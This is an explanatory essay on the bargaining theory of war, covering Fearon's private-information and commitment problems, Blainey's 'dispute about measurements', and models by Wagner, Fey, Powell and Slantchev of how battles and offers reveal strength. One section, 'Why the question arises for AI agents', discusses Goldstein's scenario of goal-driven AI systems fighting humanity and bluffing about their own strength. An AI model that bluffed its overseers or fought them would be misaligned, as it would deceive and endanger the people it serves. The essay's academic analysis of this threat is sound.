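# How wars end by revealing information, and whether AI agents could settle without fighting

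## Why rational opponents fight at all, and what a war can teach them

The bargaining model of war is a family of political science theories that treat war as a way of bargaining, by force as well as by talk, over something both sides want, such as territory. It began with the question of why two sides that know war destroys lives and wealth fail to agree on a settlement beforehand. That led to a second question, which is when wars end. If the sides fight because they disagree about who would win, fighting should resolve the disagreement, and the war should end once they have learned enough.

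Some writers on artificial intelligence now ask both questions about AI agents. The term can mean either a system that negotiates or fights on behalf of a state or firm, or a possible future system with its own goals and enough power to fight for them. The theory requires only that the parties want things, compare outcomes and can hurt each other, so they need not be human.

### The bargaining range

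James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave the model its standard form. Fighting destroys value, so whatever division a war ends with, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. This is true even when one side expected to gain from the war, so expecting to gain does not explain why it happened. Baliga and Sjostrom point out that the balance of power and contested borders do not explain war either, since neither accounts for why the parties did not settle.

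Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they go to war, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war costs A an amount c and B an amount d. A then expects p − c from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − d. A peaceful division that gives A a share x is better than war for A if x is above p − c, and better than war for B if x is below p + d. Both sides therefore prefer any division between those two points to fighting. This set of divisions is the bargaining range, and its width is c + d, the combined cost of the war. In Fearon's example, two people must either agree on how to split 100 dollars or pay 20 dollars each to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30.

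The result depends on three assumptions. Both sides know that there is a true probability that A would win, even if they disagree about its value. Neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. Finally, the sides can divide the prize. An indivisible prize, such as a throne, could in principle leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Fearon thinks that side payments or taking turns would usually make one possible, and Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems, which come up below.

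### Private information, and the reasons to lie about it

Fearon's first explanation for why two sides fight even though a better deal exists is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has reasons to misrepresent them.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. B is either a strong type, which wins a war with probability 0.7, or a weak type, which wins with probability 0.3. Only B knows its type.

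| | B is strong | B is weak |
|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| What B expects from war | 60 | 20 |
| What A expects from war | 20 | 60 |
| Shares for B that suit both sides | 60 to 80 | 20 to 40 |

Each column has a bargaining range of the usual width, 20, but the two ranges do not overlap, so no single offer is right for both types.

Suppose A makes one final offer, which B either accepts or answers with war. A has only two offers worth considering. If A offers 60, both types of B accept and A keeps 40. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, while a strong B refuses and A gets its war value of 20. An offer between 20 and 60 gives B more than 20 would, but a strong B still refuses it. If A believes B is weak with probability q, the low offer gives A an expected 80q + 20(1 − q), or 20 + 60q, which exceeds 40 when q is above 1/3. A therefore makes the low offer,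 and risks war, when it thinks the chance that B is weak is greater than one in three.

At q = 1/2, the gamble gives A 50 on average, compared with a safe 40, and leads to war half the time. A strong B ends up with 60 either way, but a weak B gets 20 instead of the 60 it would have received from the cautious offer. Higher war costs would make A more cautious. If war cost A 30 instead of 10, the threshold for gambling would rise from q = 1/3 to q = 1/2. Fearon proves a general version, in which A's best demand carries some risk of war whenever A's costs are low enough.

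An observer still can't predict from this whether a particular war will happen, because the same offer of 20 produces peace with one B and war with the other. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* concludes more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ended in war is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads.

A can't learn B's strength by asking, because B will claim to be strong whether or not it is. A weak B that passed for strong would get 60 instead of 20. Fearon shows that if announcements have no direct effect on payoffs and A does not randomize its demands, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is unchanged. His historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister truthfully warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against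 Serbia, but Berlin had discounted the warning in advance. Three days earlier the German state secretary, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

An action can persuade when words cannot, but only if a weak B would lose too much by copying it. Many such actions, like mobilising an army, themselves raise the risk of war.

A side can also have reason to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. According to Fearon, Japan was willing to compromise and would have gained if Russia had understood all this. But Russia had no reason to believe a bare claim of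 strength, and explaining in detail how Japan meant to win would have made winning less likely. The explanation would have hurt Japan's chances even if Japan were honest and Russia ready to believe it, so this problem is separate from bluffing.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other explanation is the commitment problem, which can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Both sides know of a settlement they prefer to war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it and nobody could stop it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

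Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100 and know each other's strength exactly. If each would win a war with probability 0.5 and fighting costs each side 10, both prefer any split that gives each more than 40. Now suppose that whoever strikes first wins with probability 0.65. A surprise attack is then worth 55 to either side, so each must receive at least 55 to refrain from attacking, but the prize is only 100. Some splits are still better for both sides than war, but none holds without an enforcer. In general, this happens when the increase in the probability of winning from attacking instead of defending (here 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3) is larger than the two sides' combined costs as a share of the prize (here 0.2).

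Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war so directly. He finds no leader reasoning that way even in July 1914. He thinks these advantages more often narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve. In his remaining cases, power shifts over time or because one side makes a concession. Finland, for example, refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it feared what he would demand next.

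What a war can teach depends on which of the two explanations applies. When A does not know B's type, fighting can reveal it. The gunslingers, however, already know everything relevant about each other, and a battle gives them no new reason to trust a promise.

### War as a measurement

The idea that fighting reveals information is older than the formal models of it. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, held that war serves a political aim, so it can stop when the aim is no longer worth the sacrifice. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling described most conflicts as bargaining. Johnson (2026), in *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, an introduction for military officers, also credits Schelling with the point that battle reduces uncertainty about each side's capabilities and resolve, so that both can revise their aims. Johnson adds that combat may not remove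 the uncertainty altogether.

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, and end when the fighting has brought them into rough agreement. He called war "a dispute about measurements" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). His theory implied, contrary to the accepted view of the time, that a clear preponderance of power should keep the peace better than a balance, because nobody can misread it.

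The running example reproduces Blainey's situation if A thinks B is weak with probability q = 0.9 when B is in fact strong. A then puts its own chance of winning at 0.66, and B puts its own at 0.7. These cannot both be right. A will not take less than 56 and B will not take less than 60, but there is only 100 to share. Whenever q is above 1/2, their minimum demands add up to more than 100, so no split satisfies both.

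But A starts gambling at q = 1/3. When q is between 1/3 and 1/2, there is a split that both sides, by their own estimates, would prefer to war, yet A still makes the low offer because it hopes for more. War can therefore happen without clashing hopes of victory. Fearon goes further, arguing that A and B can agree completely about who would win and still fight if A is unsure how much B minds the cost.

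Fearon also asks how rational leaders could both expect to win. Blainey attributed this to national moods and wishful thinking. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, holds that rational people with the same information reach the same estimate of who will win, so rational leaders can disagree only if they have private information. Each leader should then distrust his own estimate, since it leaves out whatever the other side knows.

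Fey and Ramsay proved that suspicion as a theorem in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). In their opening example, Alice and Bob each roll one die and see only their own. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. A naive Alice plays on a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob reasons as she does, so if he agrees to play he holds at least a 4, and her own 4 can at best tie. She stops playing on a 4, and so does Bob. Now a willing Bob holds a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can at best tie too. But if both play only on a 6, they always tie and still pay the fee, so neither plays, whatever the roll.

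In the theorem, private reports about troops and allies take the place of the dice. It assumes that the sides began with the same beliefs, that they draw every inference their information allows, and that war is a public event. In every situation where war breaks out, side 1 must expect at least as much from war, after costs, as from settling, so this must also hold on average over all those situations. The same is true for side 2 over the same situations, because both sides can see that a war is on. The two sides' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares in a settlement, so adding the two averages together would require 1 to be at least 1 plus the costs of the war. That is impossible, so such wars cannot happen in equilibrium. Fey and Ramsay find that the result still holds under some departures from perfect reasoning, for instance when leaders ignore bad news.

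Fey and Ramsay's theorem rules out the part of Blainey's account in which two fully rational governments go to war because each, knowing that the other is equally willing, still expects to come out ahead. The proof requires that war happen only if both sides stand firm, and that either can always fall back on a settlement whose terms do not depend on threats. Suppose the fallback in the running example is an even split. A weak B takes it. Only a strong B stands firm, so an A that sees B standing firm knows it would get 20 from war, and takes the 50. Fey and Ramsay say that they chose these conditions to isolate one explanation, and that real crises need not meet them. If B alone can start a war, a strong B will attack to get 60 instead of 50, whatever A infers. In the original example, where A makes a final offer, A has no fallback once B refuses, so the theorem does not rule out A's gamble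 above 1/3.

In the dice game, an opponent's willingness to fight is evidence that your own chances are worse than you thought. Leaders may not learn this way. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear case, in any international crisis, of leaders concluding from a rival's firmness that the rival was militarily stronger than they had thought, though they often revised their view of its resolve. This is a problem for explanations of war that centre on private information about strength. But Fearon's observation concerns crises, and a lost battle is harder to explain away than a rival's firmness in negotiations.

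### Why the question arises for AI agents

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to conflict between people and the more distant kind of AI system, meaning systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with us.

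Goldstein argues that information failures are especially likely between humans and AIs, because the strength of an AI system is unusually hard to estimate. Benchmark scores do not convert into a chance of victory. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to extrapolate from, and the fighting might be over data and networks, where there is little history to go on. Weapons that harm people may not affect software. Training produces strategies that engineers did not write and cannot easily interpret. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar settings and make decisions far faster than people do.

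All of this could be true without making war more likely, as Goldstein recognises. If both sides are equally uncertain, they may still agree on the odds. In the running example at q = 1/2, suppose that B does not know its own type either. B now rates its chance of winning at 0.5 and will accept 40, so A offers 40 and nobody fights. War requires a difference in what the two sides know or believe, and Goldstein gives three ways one could arise. Humans and AIs may analyse the same data differently. People who think that AI systems can never be more than docile tools will rate their own chance of winning at 1. Bluffing also works better when the honest estimate is so vague.

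Of these, only bluffing is a rational explanation in Fearon's sense, and it requires B to know more about itself than A can find out. Some of Goldstein's reasons suggest that an AI would have this advantage, above all the difficulty of reading its strategies from outside. Others, such as the lack of any past war, leave the AI as ignorant as its opponent. The informational case for war therefore depends heavily on how well such a system would know its own fighting strength, which is an open question.

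The problem is narrower for systems that act on behalf of states or firms. A rival can assess their principals' histories, budgets and armies, but not the quality of the software that directs them, so the worry about measurement still applies there. A related debate concerns human governments that might attack a rival to keep it from building superintelligence first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to that race and puts more weight on commitment problems.

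### From a lottery to a process

The discussion so far has treated war as a costly lottery in which bargaining stops, one draw decides who wins, and the winner takes the prize. This model is enough to explain why wars start, but it is poorly suited to explaining how they end, because nothing happens in it between the first shot and the result.

Once B has refused 20, A knows that B is strong. Both sides now know that any share for B between 60 and 80 would be better for each of them than war. They fight only because the lottery model allows no further offers. Real belligerents can keep negotiating, so *Rationalist Theories of War* treats war as "simultaneous processes of fighting and bargaining". R. Harrison Wagner's model of 2000 was among the early ones to let the sides negotiate between battles.

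When war is a process of this sort, A can raise its offer after a refusal or a lost battle, before most of the war's losses occur. Fey and Ramsay describe the resulting view of how wars end, in which the sides fight until their estimates of the outcome converge and then settle. But when A can make a second offer, a weak B that accepted 20 when the offer was final has a reason to refuse it, since a refusal may persuade A that B is strong.

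## How a battle changes what each side believes

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, contrasts behaviour at the bargaining table, which a side can manipulate, with battlefield results, which it cannot. A weak B can refuse an offer in order to look strong, but it can't win battles at will. Because battles are partly luck and the weaker side sometimes wins, A has to work out how far a single result should change its estimate of B's strength.

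### Updating on one battle

Under Bayes' rule, A's belief in a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its earlier belief multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

In the running example, the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. Suppose the two sides fight one battle before A makes its final offer, and B wins it with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A initially thinks the two types are equally likely. In 100 such battles, B would win 50 on average, 35 when it is strong and 15 when it is weak. So if B wins, A should lower its estimate of the chance that B is weak from 0.5 to 15 in 50, or 0.3. If B loses, A should raise that estimate to 0.7.

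A victory for B therefore lowers A's belief that B is weak to below one in three, the point at which A stops gambling. A offers 60, both types accept, and the war ends. After a defeat for B, A has more reason to offer only 20, because that gamble is now worth 62 to A on average, up from 50 before the battle, while offering 60 is still worth 40. A weak B accepts the 20, and a strong B fights on. The battle cuts the chance of a full war from 50% to 15%, because A now makes the low offer only after B loses, and only a strong B rejects it.

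In this example, A's offer is final, so a weak B gains nothing by holding out for a better one. The example also leaves out the cost of the battle and assumes that the result does not change the odds in the larger war. Only A learns anything, since B already knows its own type.

A longer run of battles works the same way. Each victory for B multiplies the odds that it is weak by 3/7, and each defeat multiplies them by 7/3, so only the difference between B's victories and defeats matters. In Blainey's situation, A is 90 percent sure that B is weak, but B is strong. One victory for B lowers A's confidence only to 79 percent. A still won't take less than about 52 and B still won't take less than 60, so no settlement is acceptable to both. B would need a lead of four victories before A made the generous offer.

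### Three models of a war fought battle by battle

Nearly all wars end because the two sides agree to stop while both could still fight. *Bargaining and War* (Wagner, 2000) starts from this fact. If a war is going to end in an agreement anyway, explaining the war means explaining why the two sides needed to fight before they could reach one.

On this view, the costly lottery can represent either a fight to the finish or the two sides' prewar expectations about the eventual settlement and the cost of reaching it, according to Wikisum's *Wagner*, a set of graduate students' notes on the article. Wagner wanted a model that allowed for the second. In it, the sides take turns making offers, as in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, and whoever rejects an offer makes the next one. What each side will accept depends on how it would do in a fight to the finish, which depends on the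 value of winning and of losing, the chance of each, how soon one side is likely to be disarmed, and the cost of each period of fighting.

If both sides knew all these quantities, the threatened state would concede enough to avoid war. Slantchev reaches a similar result in a model where chance decides each battle, so randomness alone is not enough to cause a war. In Wagner's account, the two sides fight because they have different expectations about these quantities. He calls limited fighting "an experiment that allows states to test competing hypotheses" about how a fight to the finish would go. The war ends when the results bring the two sides' expectations close enough for one to accept the other's offer, or when one side can no longer fight.

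A battle also changes the military position, unlike an experiment, which usually leaves what it measures unchanged. Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner included this effect in their 2002 model, where each side has a limited stock of military resources and every battle uses some of them up. Only one side makes offers, and it is uncertain how strong the other side is. It learns from the result of each battle and from the other side's rejection of its last offer. The war ends when the other side accepts an offer or when one side has nothing left to fight with. Slantchev points out that Filson and Werner worked out only a two-period case in detail, which they obtained by assuming that resources were very scarce.

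A simplified version shows how much difference the resources make. Suppose each side collapses when it loses its second battle, so the war is the best of three. As in the running example, a strong B wins each battle with probability 0.7 and a weak B with probability 0.3. A strong B would then win the war with probability 0.78 and a weak B with probability 0.22. If A initially thinks the two types are equally likely, it puts B's chance of winning the war at 0.5. If B wins the first battle, A's belief that B is weak falls to 0.3, which by itself would raise its estimate of B's chance to 0.61. But B also now needs only one more victory, which raises the estimate to 0.79. More than half of the increase comes from this change in position, and B could claim that part even if A had known B's type all along.

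The change in position can also make it matter less whether B is secretly strong or weak. Before the first battle, a strong B was 57 percentage points more likely to win the war than a weak B. After the battle, the difference is 40 points, whichever side won. As a war gets closer to its end, the two sides have less to disagree about, even apart from what they have learned.

Alastair Smith and Allan Stam's *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004) treats war as a random walk along a row of fortresses between two capitals. Each battle moves the front one fortress forward or back by chance, and a side that loses all its fortresses loses the war. In Filson and Werner's model every battle brings exhaustion nearer, but in this one a side can win back what it has lost, so the front may move back and forth for a long time without reaching either end. Again, only one side makes offers.

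The models also differ in what the sides are uncertain about. In Filson and Werner's model, one side knows something that the other doesn't. In Smith and Stam's, the two sides start with different opinions about who would win a war fought to a decision, and both learn from the same battles. Slantchev describes the war in Smith and Stam's model as ending in a settlement after the sides' expectations converge on stalemate.

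Suppose A starts out as if it had seen B win three of ten earlier battles, while B starts out as if it had won seven of ten. Each estimates B's chance of winning the next battle from B's record so far, counting the ten imaginary battles along with the real ones, so they begin at 30 and 70 percent. If they then fight ten real battles and win five each, A's estimate rises to 8 out of 20, or 40 percent, and B's falls to 60 percent. After forty real battles, evenly divided, they are at 46 and 54 percent. Neither side is ahead, but their estimates are now close enough that a small cost of fighting would make settling attractive to both.

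Scholars dispute whether rational leaders could start out with such different beliefs. Fey and Ramsay, whose theorem requires the two sides to begin with the same beliefs, or common priors, objected in 2006 to the way the 2004 article presented the divergence. Smith and Stam's reply, *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006), explicitly assumes that the two nations do not have common priors. Both sides can therefore remain optimistic in this model. If A thinks that B is mistaken, A learns nothing about its own chances from B's willingness to fight, and only the battles can change A's mind. Slantchev regards Smith and Stam's players as nonrational, and says this makes their results hard to compare with other models. The assumption may still describe real governments better than the theorem does, since Fearon knew of no clear case of leaders inferring a rival's strength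 from its firmness.

### Strength and the will to bear costs

In the examples so far, A has been unsure how strong B is. If A is instead unsure how much B minds the losses from war, A learns much less from battles.

Suppose A knows that B would win a war with probability 0.5, but not whether the war would cost B 10 or 30. If the cost is 10, B is resolute and expects 40 from war. If it is 30, B is reluctant and expects 20. Both types would accept an offer of 40, but only the reluctant type would accept 20. A faces the same kind of gamble as before. Its own war cost is still 10, so it makes the low offer when it thinks the chance that B is reluctant is above one half. Both types are equally likely to win a battle, so by Bayes' rule the results don't change A's belief about which type it faces, however many battles they fight.

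A can learn about B's resolve from what B does after the battle. If B has suffered heavy losses and still refuses a modest offer, the losses probably trouble it less than A had hoped. However, B chooses how to respond, so it may refuse as a bluff even if it is reluctant to keep fighting.

Battle results can give some information about resolve if resolve affects effort. A government that minds casualties less may send more troops and so win more often. A victory by B would then be evidence of B's determination as well as its strength, but A would have trouble telling which had produced it. The difference matters if A is trying to predict whether B will keep up the effort for another year.

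Fey (2015) notes in *Learning to Fight* that most existing models placed the uncertainty in the costs of war. He placed it in the likelihood of victory instead, because he wanted to study what fighting reveals. That choice is reasonable, but it limits how widely his results apply. If a war starts because one side has misjudged the other's resolve, battle results alone will not correct the mistake.

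### When news makes war more likely

Even when the uncertainty is about strength, a battle can push a settlement further away. The political scientist Donald Wittman argued in 1979 that a side whose prospects improve will ask for more while its opponent becomes willing to accept less, so it is unclear whether agreement becomes more or less likely. Fey shows that a battle can move the sides further from a settlement even when both are fully rational and every result is informative.

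In the running example, suppose A begins by thinking that B is weak with probability 0.3. That is below the threshold of one third, so A would offer 60 and there would be no war. But before A makes the offer, B loses a border skirmish, and A now thinks B is as likely to be weak as strong. A offers 20 instead, and the risk of war rises from zero to one half. B loses such a skirmish 42 percent of the time, so before anyone knows the result, the chance that the skirmish leads to war is 21 percent. A still benefits from the information, which raises its expected return from 40 to about 44. A weak B that loses the skirmish is worse off, because it gets 20 instead of 60.

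The two sides can get such information without fighting each other. Fey mentions espionage and war games, and the observers that European countries sent to the American Civil War. Governments could also learn about American and Soviet aircraft from the air battles over Lebanon in 1982.

In Fey's main model, A thinks B's chance of winning the war could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. B knows the true value. A sees one or more signals, each of which favours B with a probability equal to that value, and then makes a final offer.

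If war would take 10 points from each side and there is no signal, A's best offer is 10. Only a B whose chance of winning is below 0.2 accepts it, so the risk of war is 80 percent. A offers so little because war would destroy little and a weak B would give up nearly the whole prize. Raising the offer by one point loses A one point with each B that would have accepted anyway, but gains A the 20 points that war would have destroyed with each B that accepts only because of the increase.

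Then B wins the skirmish. High values of B's chance of winning the war are now more probable than low ones, and A raises its offer from 10 to 30. B will accept 30 if its chance is at most 0.4, but a chance that low has become unlikely, so the risk of war rises from 80 to 84 percent. A would have had to offer about 35 to keep the risk at 80 percent. It doesn't, because the extra 5 would also go to a B that would have accepted 30, and that expected loss outweighs the gain from a lower risk of war. A is also better informed than before the skirmish, since the variance of its belief about B's chance has fallen from 1/12 to 1/18.

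Fey's result does not contradict an earlier one by William Reed. Reed showed in a similar model that reducing the variance makes war less likely if the mean stays the same, but a real battle also changes the mean. A learns that B is stronger or weaker than A had thought, and changes its offer accordingly.

In general, if the two sides' combined costs are a fraction C of the prize, the risk of war is 1 − C with no signal and 1 − 4C² after one signal in B's favour, as long as C is below one half. The signal therefore raises the risk when C is below one quarter. When C is above three quarters, a signal in B's favour makes A so cautious that every B accepts, while a signal in A's favour raises the risk, provided that A's own cost is at least a quarter of the prize. In both cases, the signal that raises the risk arrives half the time.

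Even with more signals, the signals can still make war more likely. For any fixed number k of signals, Fey proves that there are costs of war for which this happens with probability at least k/(k + 1), or nine in ten for nine signals. But the proof allows the costs to be as small as necessary, and Fey's bound for a definite range of costs is much weaker. With five signals and combined costs below about 12 percent of the prize, the signals make war more likely with probability at least one in six.

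These probabilities measure how often the risk rises, and the rises are often small. At combined costs of 12 percent, the risk with no signals is already 88 percent, so no set of signals could add more than 12 points. The falls can be larger. In the example with costs of 10 each, a signal in A's favour reduces the risk from 80 to 67 percent. Since either signal is equally likely, the average risk after one signal is about 76 percent, down from 80. So in that example a skirmish makes war less likely on average, even though half of all skirmishes make it more likely. In the two-type case, the average risk instead rises from zero to 21 percent. The average can move either way because a signal may lead A to stop gambling, if it was already doing so, or to start, if it was just cautious enough to make the generous offer.

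The rise is also temporary. Fey shows that, for any given costs, the risk of war goes to zero as the number of signals grows without limit, because A learns B's strength almost exactly and can make an offer just good enough for B to accept. Blainey's expectation that fighting teaches the two sides to agree is therefore right in the long run, but this may take many signals when the costs of war are low.

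Fey relaxes one of his simplifications by letting the battle weaken the loser as well as reveal something about it. If a defeat multiplies A's chance of winning the war by 0.8, a signal in B's favour still makes war more likely, but only when the combined costs are below a fifth of the prize instead of a quarter.

The other variation lets A make an offer before the signal as well as after it. In equilibrium, no type of B accepts the first offer, though one would expect a weak B to settle before a battle exposed it. A knows that only the weakest types would be tempted, so it has a reason to make the offer less and less generous until even they prefer to wait. The battle then takes place, and the risk of war is the same as if A had never made the first offer.

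## What offers and refusals reveal while the fighting goes on

In Fey's last variation, every type of B turns down A's early offer, so A learns nothing from the refusal. In most models of wartime bargaining, some types accept, so a refusal is evidence that B is one of the others. A weak B that refuses as a bluff has to keep fighting while it waits for a better offer, and fighting is more dangerous for a weak B than for a strong one.

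### Rising offers

Suppose the war in the running example is fought in rounds. Before each round A makes an offer, and if B refuses, they fight one round, which costs each side 3. A's army collapses during a round with probability 0.21. B's army collapses with probability 0.09 if B is strong and 0.49 if B is weak. A side that collapses loses the whole prize of 100. Otherwise A makes another offer. A strong B that never settled would win 70 percent of the time and a weak B 30 percent, as before. Fighting to the end costs a strong B 10 on average and a weak B about 4, because a weak B's wars are shorter, so it is worth 60 to a strong B and about 26 to a weak one.

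A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and opens with an offer of 36. A strong B refuses, since fighting is worth more to it. A weak B could also refuse, so that A mistakes it for strong and offers 60 next. But it has only a 30 percent chance of reaching that offer, which makes the offer worth 18 to it now. It also has a 21 percent chance that A collapses first, which is worth 21, and it loses 3 by fighting the round. Refusing is therefore worth 36 in total, no more than A's offer, so a weak B settles. If B refuses, A concludes that B is strong and offers 60 after the round.

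Economists call it screening when A makes an offer that a weak opponent accepts and a strong one refuses. A learns much more from the reply than from the fighting. A round passes without either side collapsing 30 percent of the time if B is weak and 70 percent if B is strong. Such a round lowers A's belief that B is weak from 0.5 to 0.3, while B's refusal of an offer of 36 lowers it to zero.

Screening leaves A with 64 if B is weak. If B is strong, A gets an expected 34 instead of the 40 it could have kept by offering 60 at the start. A therefore screens when it thinks the chance that B is weak is above 0.2. If A had only one offer before a fight to the finish, it would risk the low offer only if it put that chance above about 0.37. Being able to make a second offer makes A more willing to start a war, but that war lasts one round instead of an average of more than three. When A puts the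 chance above about 0.52, it does better to open at about 29. A weak B sometimes accepts this and sometimes waits for 36, and A offers 60 only after B has refused both.

### Uncertainty about power and uncertainty about costs

Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, analysed a general model of this kind. Only the uninformed side, A, makes offers, and each battle carries a risk that one of the armies will collapse. Baliga and Sjöström (2023), in *Long Wars*, point out that the model also assumes that a settlement binds both sides for good and that nobody can negotiate during a battle. In equilibrium, A makes larger and larger offers. Slantchev, discussing an earlier version of the model, notes that A can never grow more optimistic as the war goes on, because the chance of collapse is fixed and the front never moves.

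Powell treated two kinds of uncertainty, one about how likely B is to collapse and the other about what fighting costs B. To illustrate the second, suppose each army collapses with probability 0.15 in every round, whatever B's type. A round costs A 3, a resolute B 3 and a reluctant B 9, so a fight to the finish costs them 10, 10 and 30 on average, as in the earlier example about resolve. A can again screen by first offering 34, which only a reluctant B accepts, and then offering 40.

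| | A is unsure of B's strength | A is unsure of B's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Offers | 36, then 60 | 34, then 40 |
| A screens if the chance of the weak or reluctant type is above | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A's belief in that type after a round with no collapse and no offer, starting from 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| What A expects from fighting to the end | 66 against a weak B, 20 against a strong B | 40 against either type |

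When A is unsure only about costs, it learns only from B's replies. A refusal shows that B will hold out for more, but it doesn't change A's military prospects. A expects 40 from fighting to the end and would keep 60 if it gave even the resolute type of B what that type wants, so A would always rather settle on those terms than fight to the end.

When A is unsure about strength, it also learns from a refusal that its own army is more likely to lose than it had thought. Before the refusal, an optimistic A may prefer a fight to the finish over offering what a strong B would want. At even odds, it expects about 43 from fighting and would keep only 40 if it offered 60. According to Baliga and Sjöström, Powell found that if A is confident enough that B is weak, there is some chance that the two sides fight at least one battle, however intensely they bargain between battles.

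### Slantchev's model

In Powell's model, B can only accept or refuse offers. Slantchev also lets B make offers, which it can use to signal its strength, and he lets the front move.

A and B take turns proposing how to divide a stream of benefits. If one side refuses the other's proposal, they fight one battle over one of N military objectives, such as forts, and then the side that refused makes a proposal. The position k is the number of objectives that A holds. A wins each battle with probability p, and k rises by one if A wins and falls by one if A loses. The war ends when k reaches N and A takes everything, or when k falls to 0 and B does.

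The value to A of fighting to the end from position k is W(k). It is zero at position 0 and equals the whole prize at position N. In between,

W(k) = (1 − δ)b + δ[pW(k + 1) + (1 − p)W(k − 1)].

Here b is what A gets per period while the war continues, and δ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much A cares about the next period compared with this one. The formula is recursive because the value of each position depends on the values of the positions next to it.

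For example, suppose there are four objectives and a prize of 100 per period. Each side gets 20 per period while they fight, A wins half of all battles, and δ is 0.9. Fighting to the end is worth about 20 to A if it holds one objective, 40 if it holds two and 65 if it holds three. With two objectives each, both sides expect 40, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 40 and 60 to fighting. If A wins the next battle, that range rises to between 65 and 80.

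If both sides know p, they don't fight. With two objectives each, A proposes to keep about 50.5, and B accepts because it would get no more by fighting a battle and then making its own proposal. Slantchev proves that the sides settle without fighting from any military position if their strategies depend only on the current position. Under that condition, there is exactly one equilibrium in which the sides make their offers without delay, and in it B accepts the first offer.

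He then supposes that B knows p and A does not. B may be weak, moderately strong or very strong, so A's chance of winning each battle is high, medium or low. In the equilibrium he described in 2003, if both sides are patient enough, A opens with an offer that only a weak B accepts. After a battle, a moderately strong B makes an offer that A accepts, while a very strong B demands something that A is sure to refuse. After another battle, A, now certain that B is very strong, makes an offer that B accepts.

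A very strong B makes the hopeless demand because it loses less in the battle that follows than it gains by proving its strength. It is more likely than a moderately strong B to win that battle, and so to be in a better position when the two sides settle.

### Why offers can reveal more than battles

Slantchev argues that Wagner relied too heavily on battles for information. Battles are hard to interpret, and no single result rules out any type of B, while a reply to an offer can rule out a type completely. But a weak B that imitates a strong one in negotiations will gradually reveal its weakness by losing battles.

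The two sources can conflict. Suppose A has already ruled out the weak type and puts the chance that B is very strong at 10 percent. In a numerical example from Slantchev's later correction, a moderately strong B wins a quarter of its battles and a very strong B wins 85 percent. A lowers its estimate to about 2 percent if it wins the next battle and raises it to 27 percent if it loses. A would therefore ask for more after a victory, even though B's refusal showed that B was not weak. This may explain why governments often try to improve their military position just before making a proposal.

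Slantchev concedes that offers are so informative in his model partly because he requires each side to make a counteroffer whenever it rejects one. Real governments can decline to talk, and he suggests they often put off negotiations until after an armistice because negotiating would reveal so much.

He draws from the model what he calls the Principle of Convergence, that "warfare ceases to be useful when it loses its informational content". Fighting loses that content when the two sides roughly agree on how likely the various outcomes of the war are. This is a weaker condition than Blainey's, because they need not agree on who will win and neither side has to expect defeat. In the example with four objectives, if both sides know that each has an even chance of victory, they can settle near an even split while the war is still undecided.

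The same reasoning applies to how wars begin. A weak B can gain from a war it expects to lose if A thinks B may be stronger than it is. In the example with rounds, A would offer a weak B only about 26 if it knew B's type, but it offers 36 because B could pass for strong. The uncertainty hurts a very strong B, which in Slantchev's model could have settled on good terms at once if A had known its type, but instead has to fight to prove its strength.

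In the model, wars last longer when the sides are patient, since a better settlement later is worth more to them, and when they begin with more uncertainty about each other's strength. Early wins against a strong B also prolong the war because A is slow to moderate its demands, while early defeats lead A to concede sooner.

### The correction of 2006

Three years later, Slantchev wrote a correction after Yoji Sekiya pointed out a mistake in the proof. In the 2003 equilibrium, only a moderately strong B makes an offer that A accepts, so A should be able to infer B's type from such an offer. Slantchev had calculated A's response as if A were still unsure. If A recognises that B is moderately strong, A will insist on better terms, which makes B less willing to reveal its type.

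A patient B will therefore hide how strong it is. Moderately strong and very strong types both make demands that A has to refuse, the two sides fight another battle, and A then makes an offer that only a moderately strong B accepts. In one of Slantchev's examples, there are ten objectives, A holds six, and the weak type has already been ruled out. A moderately strong B expects 0.56 of the prize if it makes a demand that A has to refuse and only 0.26 if it makes an honest offer. If the two sides are very impatient, both types make the same offer, and A accepts it. The behaviour that Slantchev described in 2003 may still occur at intermediate levels of patience, but he could not find general conditions that guarantee it.

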